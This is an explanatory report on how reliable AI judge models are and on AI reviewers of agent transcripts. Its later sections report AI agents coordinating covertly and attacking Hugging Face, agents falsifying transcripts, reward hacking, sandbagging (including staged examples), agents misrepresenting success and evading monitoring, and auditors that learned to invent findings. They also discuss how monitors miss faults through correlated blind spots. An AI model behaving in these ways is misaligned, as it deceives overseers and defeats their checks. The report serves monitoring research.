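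It is still unclear how much evidence a company needs to support an accuracy claim. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell expects regulators to ask how a company trained and tested its model, but notes that the standards are still developing. Neither case produced a court ruling on the disputed figures. Each agreement binds only the company that signed it, but the consumer protection laws behind the agreements apply much more widely. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) cites earlier FTC guidance that a performance claim may be deceptive if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions. That guidance could apply to a vendor that tests its hallucination detector on HaluEval and advertises the score to hospitals.

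## Language models as judges: a test of 21 models

Many of the tools described so far rely on one model, the judge, to grade another's output. Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, and agreement of 80% to 85% is common. But the figure depends on which answers the researchers count, and a judge can agree with people most of the time while missing most of the faults in the output.

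### Setting up a judge

The judge receives the question, the answer and a *rubric*, the written rules for grading. The rubric for the insurer's chatbot might include a rule to mark a reply as faulty if it gives an amount or a deadline that isn't in the policy passage. The judge returns a label or a score in a fixed format that other software can read.

A simple rubric seems to work best. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting judges on four sets of expert-graded answers. Giving the judge a single rubric reduced its error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than any other method. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse, as did having software search for a better prompt.

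The developer also chooses whether the judge gives each answer a single score or makes a *pairwise* choice, picking the better of two answers to the same question or declaring a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that single scores may miss small differences and can shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of models grows, since 21 models make 210 pairs. A tool that monitors one live chatbot has only one answer to each question, so it normally uses single scores. Pairwise choices are more useful for comparing an old version of a chatbot with a new one.

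A judge also does better with a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to six when they told it to solve the problem before grading, and to three when they had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and put that solution in the judge's prompt. GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misjudged, but seeing a wrong answer misled it. GPT-4 is an old model, but the remedy takes little extra computation. In hallucination checks, the source passage serves as the reference.

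### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. In every test, the judge compared two answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labelled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs on subjects such as maths and coding, labelled by which answer is correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

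The study's main measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. If two raters each choose the first answer half the time, at random, they will agree on about half the pairs. Kappa is 0 for that level of agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

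These are the results for seven of the judges, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
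| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (5) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 (18) | 0.29 (19) | 0.62 (21) |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, though the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. On JudgeBench it picked the correct answer 66% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A company that chose it for its MT-Bench score would have a poor judge of maths or code.

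The other changes in rank are weaker evidence of differences between the judges, because adjacent judges' kappas on MT-Bench are less than 0.01 apart on average, and a kappa measured on 2,391 pairs has a margin of error of roughly 0.03. The same judges' scores are more than four times as far apart on JudgeBench.

The strongest judges have also improved quickly on JudgeBench. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge built on GPT-4o scored 57%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro now scores 96%. Some of that gap comes from differences in method, since GPT-4o scored 67% in the 2026 test, but most of it is real progress.

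### Where the ties went

Norman and colleagues emphasise the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. They conclude that, on MT-Bench, raw agreement overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones by 34 to 41 points. Part of that gap seems to come from comparing different sets of answers.

The 85% leaves out every pair that the human rater called a tie. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers and call 200 of them ties, and the judge never declares a tie:

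| | People prefer A | People prefer B | People call it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 340 | 60 | 100 |
| Judge prefers B | 60 | 340 | 100 |

On the 800 pairs without ties, the judge agrees with people 85% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.70. On all 1,000 pairs, agreement is 68% and chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is 0.47. Reporting the 85% agreement alongside the 0.47 kappa would make the correction for chance look much larger than it is.

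The kappas almost certainly include ties. The paper mentions leaving ties out only when it defines raw agreement. It describes the MT-Bench labels as A, B or tie and puts chance agreement at about a third, which makes sense only if ties are included. With chance agreement at one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the reported 0.51. For both published figures to come from the same pairs, chance agreement would have to be 69%, which is implausible for labels that the paper calls balanced.

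If so, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on about 67% of all MT-Bench pairs. Roughly half of its 34-point gap then comes from putting the ties back, and the other half from correcting for chance. RewardBench has no ties, and Gemini's gap there is only six points, close to what the correction for chance should produce.

There is a similar oddity on JudgeBench, where Gemini has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa. The two measures would be very unlikely to rank such accurate judges differently if both covered the same pairs. Perhaps the raw figure also leaves out pairs on which the judge gave no clear verdict.

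People don't agree with one another much more often than this. In Zheng and colleagues' original MT-Bench data, two people agreed on 63% of the first-round comparisons when ties counted and 81% when they didn't. GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% and 85%, respectively. If chance agreement is a third, the 63% figure gives a kappa of about 0.45, slightly lower than Gemini's 0.51. The comparison is rough, because Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when they swapped the answers. Still, a kappa of 0.51 on MT-Bench probably reflects people's different tastes in chatbot answers more than a failure of the judge.

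He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, propose a fairer comparison. They sort the items by how much the human raters agreed, then compare the judge with one human whose ratings they had set aside. It is not unusual for a judge to disagree with people on items where the people are divided, but disagreement is more worrying where they are unanimous.

Norman and colleagues are right to recommend reporting kappa, since raw agreement means little unless we know how much would occur by chance. But a low kappa can have several causes, so a buyer should ask what kappa two people would get on the same items.

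### Position, length and repetition

A judge has *position bias* if it favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure this by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs and 2.0% of JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of JudgeBench pairs.

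Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, changed its verdict on 19% and 37%. But when given the same pair again in the same order, it nearly always gave the same verdict, scoring 0.99 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect. A vendor that reports only this kind of repeatability gives little evidence that its judge is good, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be useless but still score 1.

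Norman and colleagues found this combination of repeatability and strong position bias in Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their figures for the bias are hard to reconcile. They define position bias as how far one position's share of wins departs from 50%, so Qwen's bias of 0.192 would mean that one position won 69% of the time. But if Qwen changed its verdict on only 19% of pairs when the order was swapped, and rarely declared ties, no position could win more than about 59%. The published figure may be the difference between the two positions' shares, which would be twice the bias as defined. In that case neither judge would exceed the paper's limit of 0.10, though both would still be too sensitive to order.

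Repeatability also depends on the temperature setting. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness. According to earlier work they cite, judges repeat their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores varied so much between runs that some were almost arbitrary.

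Bias toward longer answers used to be a serious problem. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers containing lists by adding a reworded copy of each answer's list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. In the 2026 test, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is encouraging, but the newer test didn't hold quality constant, so a judge that favors padding could still show no correlation if the shorter answers in the sample were usually better.

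Judges can have other biases. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 12, including a preference for answers with an invented book citation and a preference for the judge's own writing. A company comparing two versions of a chatbot can deal with position bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict stays the same, though this doubles the cost. Position bias can't affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, so the results on it have little relevance to most live monitoring.

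### Judges that accept nearly everything

A study by the National University of Singapore tested a task closer to what monitoring tools do. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether each piece of feedback from all 14 models was valid. Invalid feedback suggested a wrong fix or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the researchers checked the judges' verdicts against those labels.

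Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback (specificity) but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback (sensitivity). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

Raw agreement hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with 96% specificity and 25% sensitivity would agree with the experts on 91% of items, while a program that accepted everything would agree on 92.5%. Only a third of the judge's flags would be correct. Its kappa, about 0.24, would be a better warning than its raw agreement.

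The task was difficult, since a judge had to work out what the student meant, what the code did and whether the suggested fix would work. Comparing a dollar figure with a policy passage is much easier. All 14 models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges probably catch more faults. But a company can't assume its own judge does until it has tested the judge on faulty outputs.

Even a majority vote of all 14 judges left an error of up to 14.8 percentage points in the estimated share of valid feedback, partly because about 10% of the verdicts were missing or in the wrong format. Repairing most of these verdicts reduced the error to 4.8 points. Jain and colleagues reduced the largest error to 2.8 points by rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected.

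That method still caught only 31% of the invalid feedback, and it wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. If 7.5% of all items were invalid, it would flag about 6.5%. That total is nearly right, but almost two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. This might be acceptable to a manager who needs only a rate for a dashboard, but an engineer trying to find and fix the faulty answers would mostly be reviewing sound ones.

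### Correcting the measured rate

A company that knows its judge's error rates can correct the share of answers it flags, as in the earlier example of 10,000 chatbot answers. In terms of sensitivity and specificity, the correction is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In that example, the correction turned a flagged share of 6.5% into the true rate of 2%. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

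*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues) shows that the uncorrected share of answers a judge flags as wrong can be higher or lower than the true share. Suppose a judge flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 50% of answers are wrong, it flags 40% of all answers, and if 10% are wrong, it flags 16%. A model that cut its error rate from 50% to 10% would therefore appear to improve by 24 percentage points instead of 40.

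The divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, determines how much a real difference shrinks in the measured rate, and it is 0.6 for that judge. With the Singapore error rates it is 0.25 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.21, so a real fall of ten percentage points in the fault rate would appear on the dashboard as a fall of about two.

Dividing by 0.21 restores the true difference but multiplies sampling error by nearly five. If such a judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 7.5% are faulty, it will flag about 5.6% of all the answers. The corrected estimate will be 7.5%, with a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points. If people graded the same answers correctly, the margin would be 1.6 points.

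Grading more answers with the judge reduces that margin, but it doesn't correct the error from a wrong specificity value. If the company assumes the judge's specificity is 97% when it is 96%, the corrected rate rises from 7.5% to almost 12%. If it assumes 95%, the rate falls to about 3%. To measure a specificity of 96% to within one point, people would have to label nearly 1,500 sound answers.

A company that has paid for those labels could use them to estimate the fault rate directly. Suppose people label 1,000 randomly chosen answers. An estimate from those labels alone has a margin of error of 1.6 points. If the company instead uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, and then runs the judge on millions of answers, the corrected rate has a margin of over six points. Lee and colleagues worked out how good a judge must be for the corrected rate to improve on human labels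 alone. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on chatbot answers, was good enough, though the stronger ones were closer.

Another method, called PPI++, uses the human labels twice:

estimate = human fault rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's fault rate on all answers − judge's fault rate on the labelled sample).

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. When the judge is good, its verdicts on the many unlabelled answers make the estimate more precise. This method is usually the safer choice, but the labelled answers must come from the model the company is monitoring.

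### When the monitored model changes

Labelling answers is expensive, so a company may want to measure its judge's error rates once and reuse them whenever it changes its chatbot. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new chatbot produces more or fewer faults, as long as the judge is just as good at recognising them. It fails if the new chatbot's faults are harder to see or its sound answers look more suspicious.

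Suppose two chatbots both give faulty answers 10% of the time. The judge catches 80% of the faults from each, but it wrongly flags 5% of the first chatbot's sound answers and 10% of the second's, perhaps because their styles differ. If the company corrects both measured fault rates using the judge's error rates on the first chatbot, it will estimate the second's fault rate at 16%. With a judge as weak as those in the Singapore study, the same five-point difference in false alarms would raise that estimate to 31%.

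Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which the correction made things worse. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a divisor of only 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

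| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

A company that used the shared correction would have confidently chosen the worse model. Using separate error rates avoids that mistake, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranks the better model first but estimates its lead at three times the true size.

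Fiedler recommends checking whether the divisor differs between models before sharing a correction. This would have exposed the problem in biology, but a shared correction can still be wrong when the check shows no clear difference. This happened in maths, where the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model even though the two were almost equally accurate.

Jain and colleagues got better results with shared error rates. They used human labels for five models to estimate every judge's errors, then predicted the share of valid feedback for a sixth model to within 1.2 points. Their method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to another, which they call a "strong assumption." It seems to have held for feedback on similar Python exercises, but a company whose chatbot answers varied questions has less reason to rely on it. Such a company should have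 people label a new sample after changing its model.

### Testing a judge by editing the answers

A company can check for some of a judge's weaknesses without collecting many human labels. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from RAND that edits answers and checks whether the judge responds as it should. Some edits change which verdict is correct. For the insurer, an edit could change $5,000 to $10,000 in a correct reply, which the judge should then flag. Other edits, such as adding blank lines, rewording the reply or making it longer, keep the meaning, so the verdict should stay the same.

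These tests show which changes lead the judge to make errors, which a single agreement figure can't show. In a trial of four judges on four benchmarks, none was reliable throughout. The researchers changed the formatting on three of the benchmarks, and on two of those the judges did worst on the formatting tests. Adding a few spaces could cause more errors than completely rewording the text.

The trial was small, with only ten original answers for most benchmarks. Its lowest score for reworded text was 40%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro on student essays. With ten essays, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The essays were also scored from 1 to 6, and a judge failed if it was off by one point. Gemini's average error on that benchmark was only 0.34 points, so it was a better grader than the 40% score suggests.

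The method is more useful than these first results, because a company could run the same edited answers whenever a vendor changes the judge model, much as it would run regression tests on a chatbot. But another language model usually writes the edits, and the judge may catch a larger share of them than of real faults, as with planted errors in hospital summaries. That share is therefore a poor substitute for sensitivity in the correction formula.

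### Why companies use judges anyway

The best argument for judge models is that people can't check every answer. The Singapore team needed about 200 hours to label the feedback from five models, or roughly 2.4 minutes per item. At that speed, checking 10,000 chatbot answers a day would take about 50 people working full time. Gemini 3.1 Pro could read the same answers for about $30 at its April 2026 list price, assuming 1,500 tokens for each answer and its source. Without a judge, most companies would leave nearly all their answers unchecked.

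People are also imperfect graders. Dev, Paskov and colleagues found that a judge model with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat people without expert knowledge, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people on subjective questions at least as well as people agree with one another. This agreement is weaker support for using judges to check facts, because a judge can share the popular view and still be wrong.

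A judge can also explain its verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's reasoning to people who had disagreed with its verdict. These people called the verdict reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own 34% of the time. Some had probably missed something, but a fluent explanation can also persuade someone to accept a mistake, so reviewers should record their own verdict before reading the judge's.

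Judges are most dependable when the difference between two systems is large. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, likewise found that judges' rankings correlated poorly with people's when the systems were similar in quality. A company can therefore use a judge to reject a clearly worse chatbot, but the judge may miss an update that lowers quality by two or three points.

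## AI models that review the logs of other AI agents

A judge model usually grades one answer at a time. An AI agent, which carries out a long task by running commands and using other software, may work for days and leave a log of millions of words, called a *transcript*. Other AI models increasingly do the reading needed to find out whether the agent cheated or ignored its instructions.

### A thousand transcripts and six days

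In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

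The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, to read them all. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading and spent about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

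The researchers ran twelve searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. In each search, Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the entries that matched, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of Sol then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up what they found. The researchers no longer had to read every transcript, but the reviewers produced well over a thousand pages in total, and the researchers had little time to read the results of three of the searches.

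Some of this work was easy to check. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so the reviewers wrote a program to estimate them. OpenAI supplied 20 true times for comparison, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. In another task, a reviewer had to find which agent had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It located the exact action for 93 of them and a likely author for six more. Summaries of what an agent had been trying to do were much harder to check, because a person first had to understand the surrounding transcript.

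### METR's warnings about its own reviewers

METR expects that the AI reviewers made errors nobody caught, because they made several that took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. An early search for deception missed falsified transcript entries. The researchers came across some in follow-up work, ran a new search specifically for tampering and found at least 96 cases. A reviewer may therefore miss a fault that its instructions cover but don't specifically describe.

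METR also found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with an innocent-sounding description, and the reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second reviewer to check the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR worries that its report may therefore describe the agents too charitably.

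*Who Audits the Auditors?* similarly warns that AI auditors in general might become less independent just because the model they audit explains itself to them. An agent's transcript is full of its justifications, and a reviewer that reads the agent's private reasoning can't avoid them.

Finally, METR warned that its method offered no protection if the reviewers lied. Sol was an awkward choice of reviewer because about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. METR noticed no lies but wasn't confident that it would have. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the team doesn't believe the reviewer deceived it but can't confirm this. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, called the effort a "slop-vestigation", only half joking, and noted that the reviewers were about as capable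 as the agents they were reviewing.

The researchers also depended on OpenAI for the reviewing model. METR took no payment, but it used free credits, and OpenAI's safety filters blocked some of the analysis until the company switched them off for the team. Such dependence can have the same effect as an auditor's commercial interest in a good result, because a company that controls the reviewing model can make an investigation easy or nearly impossible. METR says OpenAI was helpful and raised the team's usage limit tenfold.

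METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' errors. That is probably right, but the work would have taken 65 years. The realistic alternative was to read a few dozen transcripts by hand, which would have given a reliable account of those agents but little idea of what the other thousand had done.

### Reviewers tested against human labels

Judging whether such reviewers are good enough depends partly on testing them against transcripts that people have already labelled. METR (2025) published a set of these, called MALT, ten months before its investigation. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest.

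The most important behaviours to catch are *reward hacking*, which is cheating on a task (for example, by rigging the test that scores it), and *sandbagging*, which is deliberately doing worse than one can. METR asked models to read each transcript and rate how suspicious it was from 0 to 10. It set the threshold so that 5% of harmless transcripts raised a false alarm, about as many as its staff could check. At that threshold, the best models caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

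Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with two of the original reviewers, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Newer models therefore seem better at detecting reward hacking, but sandbagging is about as hard to detect as it was a year earlier.

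Both results probably overstate how well the reviewers perform. METR found MALT's 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking for odd scores, searching for suspicious words and using AI classifiers, then had people confirm them. The dataset leaves out any cheating these methods missed, so "nearly all" means nearly all of the cheating already found. With only 103 examples, METR's 87% also has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points.

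A bigger problem with the sandbagging figure is that most of the sandbagging was staged. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in 1,505 runs. Claude's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, so METR had a second model rewrite those passages to make the sabotage look like Claude's own idea. In the resulting transcripts, the agent may state that it wants to fail. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most severe, and warns that real cases could be subtle or leave no trace in a single transcript. The 80% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers would catch agents that don't state their plans.

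When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the reviewers, the reviewers caught reward hacking about as well as before, since the cheating is usually visible in the code, but they were meaningfully worse at catching sandbagging. A company that rents a model and never receives its full reasoning should expect the same difficulty catching sandbagging.

Reviewers can also fail in simpler ways. One of the models METR used, o4-mini, gave a suspicion score of 0 to an agent that had plainly cheated, and praised its work as legitimate. Hall and Thompson wanted to test Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A company can deal with a refusal more easily than a wrong score of 0, as long as its software marks the transcript as unread rather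 than clean.

### Estimating how common a fault is, or catching every case

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but don't look feasible where catching nearly every case is very important. This is because a company can only catch more cases by lowering the threshold, which causes more false alarms.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the false alarms grow. In Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce reports on 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and around 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent announced that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions, 200 of them with a severe fault, and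 a reviewer that catches 80% of faults at a 5% false-positive rate. If the suspicion scores of faulty and sound sessions follow bell curves of equal width, these are its options:

| Share of faults the reviewer catches | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 490 |
| 95% | 10 | 1,960 |
| 99% | 2 | about 4,280 |

People would have to read almost half of all the sessions to find the last few faults. They may have even fewer thresholds to choose from with real AI reviewers, because METR found that these reviewers rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If a reviewer gives a cheating agent a 0, only a threshold that flags every session will catch it.

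Estimating how common the fault is takes much less reading. The reviewer in the first row flags 650 sessions. If people read a random 200 of these, they should find about 49 real faults, which suggests about 160 among all 650. Dividing by the 80% sensitivity accounts for the faults the reviewer missed, without the company having to find them, and gives a total of 200, or 2% of sessions, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

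Without that human reading, the company would have to assume a false-positive rate, and a small error in that rate could badly distort the estimate, as with judge models. Hall and Thompson's optimism therefore applies best when faults are fairly common or people check some of the flags.

The same distinction helps in judging METR's findings. The figure of about 700 attackers is an estimate of the first kind. If the true number among the 1,200 agents was 700, and Sol missed 10% of them and wrongly included 5% of the others, it would have counted 655. That error wouldn't change the overall conclusion. But METR also searched for agents that tried to warn a human, and found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did. A single missed warning would make the last finding wrong. METR is suitably careful about a similar question, whether any agent altered its transcript after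 the fact. It found no case but says it can't rule one out.

A developer could try to train a better reviewer, but the training can teach it to report problems that don't exist. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with AI auditors that question a model to find a hidden behaviour. When the researchers rewarded an auditor for alarming findings, it learned to manufacture them. Rewarding it for correctly identifying a planted behaviour also failed, because it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and when some of the models had nothing to find. With such models making up half of the training, the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and almost never raised a false alarm.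 These auditors held conversations and didn't read old logs, but rewarding a log reviewer only for finding misconduct would create the same incentive to invent it.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

An obvious remedy for a reviewer that misses a fifth of the faults is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same ones. If each misses a share *m* of the faulty transcripts, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then

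share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults (m = 0.2) and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss the same 4% of faults. A correlation of 0.5 raises that share to 12%, so the second reviewer catches 8 more faults in every hundred instead of 16.

A company might instead use the second reviewer to confirm the first one's flags, and the same formula applies to false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound transcripts, the results are:

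| Errors of the two reviewers | Faulty transcripts that both miss, out of 100 | Sound transcripts that both flag, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 4 | 25 |
| Correlated (r = 0.5) | 12 | about 260 |
| Identical (r = 1) | 20 | 500 |

When two AI reviewers flag the same fault in a log, their agreement is strong evidence of the fault if their errors are independent. If their errors are correlated, both may have misunderstood the transcript in the same way, and a person who sees them agree is likely to be too confident.

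There is good evidence that language models' errors are correlated. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically related from one model to another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which avoids counting them as similar merely because both are often right. The correlation was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, which makes it less useful for a company to combine the two best reviewers on the market.

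A plausible cause, given in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), is that models may share weights, data and training methods to a degree that people don't. The paper also warns that training pushes a model's mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If both points are right, a person is a more independent second reviewer than another model, but not a fully independent one.

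Multiple-choice questions aren't transcripts, so the correlation between log reviewers could be higher or lower. In Ren and colleagues' test on real chatbot conversations, which are closer to agent logs, a vote among several models did no better than the best single model, probably because they made the same mistakes. A company could measure the overlap on its own labelled transcripts. If two reviewers each missed 13 of MALT's 103 cheating runs and their errors were independent, they would share only one or two of those misses. If they shared ten, the second reviewer would catch only three of the runs the first one missed and would hardly be worth paying for.

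A large overlap in the cases that reviewers miss wouldn't prove that the models share blind spots, because some transcripts are harder for any reviewer. If an agent underperforms without leaving any trace, every reviewer will miss it. Using a reviewer from a different developer helps with shared blind spots but not with missing evidence.

### Do models favour their own family?

Apart from accidental correlated errors, a reviewer could also be biased towards its own work or towards models from the same developer. Researchers call this *self-preference*. It is difficult to measure because a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a strong model compared with a much weaker one might correctly prefer its own answer every time, and earlier tests would have counted this as bias.

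Several experiments have tried to separate a model's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the bias by subtracting a reference score, which stands for the answer's true quality, from the score the model gives its own answer. If a model gives its answer 8 and the reference score is 7, the bias is one point, regardless of how bad the competing answers are.

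*Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for quality, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, while two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. Claude and GPT judges also tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families. This finding is more relevant to METR because Sol was mostly reading the transcripts of another OpenAI model.

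*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that grade descriptions of images. Every model tested favoured its own descriptions to some extent, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. Among models built on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores that models gave one another favoured the family. This is limited evidence of a family bias, because nine or more would do so about 7% of the time if each score were equally likely to lean either way.

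The effect can also disappear when the right answer is easy to verify. In one experiment, models from four families wrote drafts that broke an instruction, then accepted or rejected a correction that a program had confirmed. They rejected corrections to their own drafts 5.1 percentage points less often than a fresh model did, with an interval from 12.9 points less to 2.7 points more. There was no sign that they defended their own work, and any such tendency was probably small.

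*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) helps explain why the results differ. It uses questions with verifiable answers and counts self-preference as harmful only when a model prefers its own wrong answer. Models did this particularly on questions they were bad at, and much less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Harmful self-preference therefore looks a lot like a correlated error, in which the misunderstanding that produced the wrong answer also makes it look right to the model, so hiding which model wrote an answer wouldn't fix the problem.

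These experiments are about the quality of answers, and reading a log for misconduct is a different task. In the closest test, METR told its reviewers which model had produced each transcript and saw no change in how well they detected sandbagging. This is weak evidence against favouritism based on a model's name, but a reviewer might still be more lenient towards reasoning that resembles its own. Hall and Thompson say they are beginning to study whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company.

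A company could give the same transcripts to reviewer models from two developers and have people read the ones where the models disagree. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that both models passed, because a fault that both miss won't show up as a disagreement.

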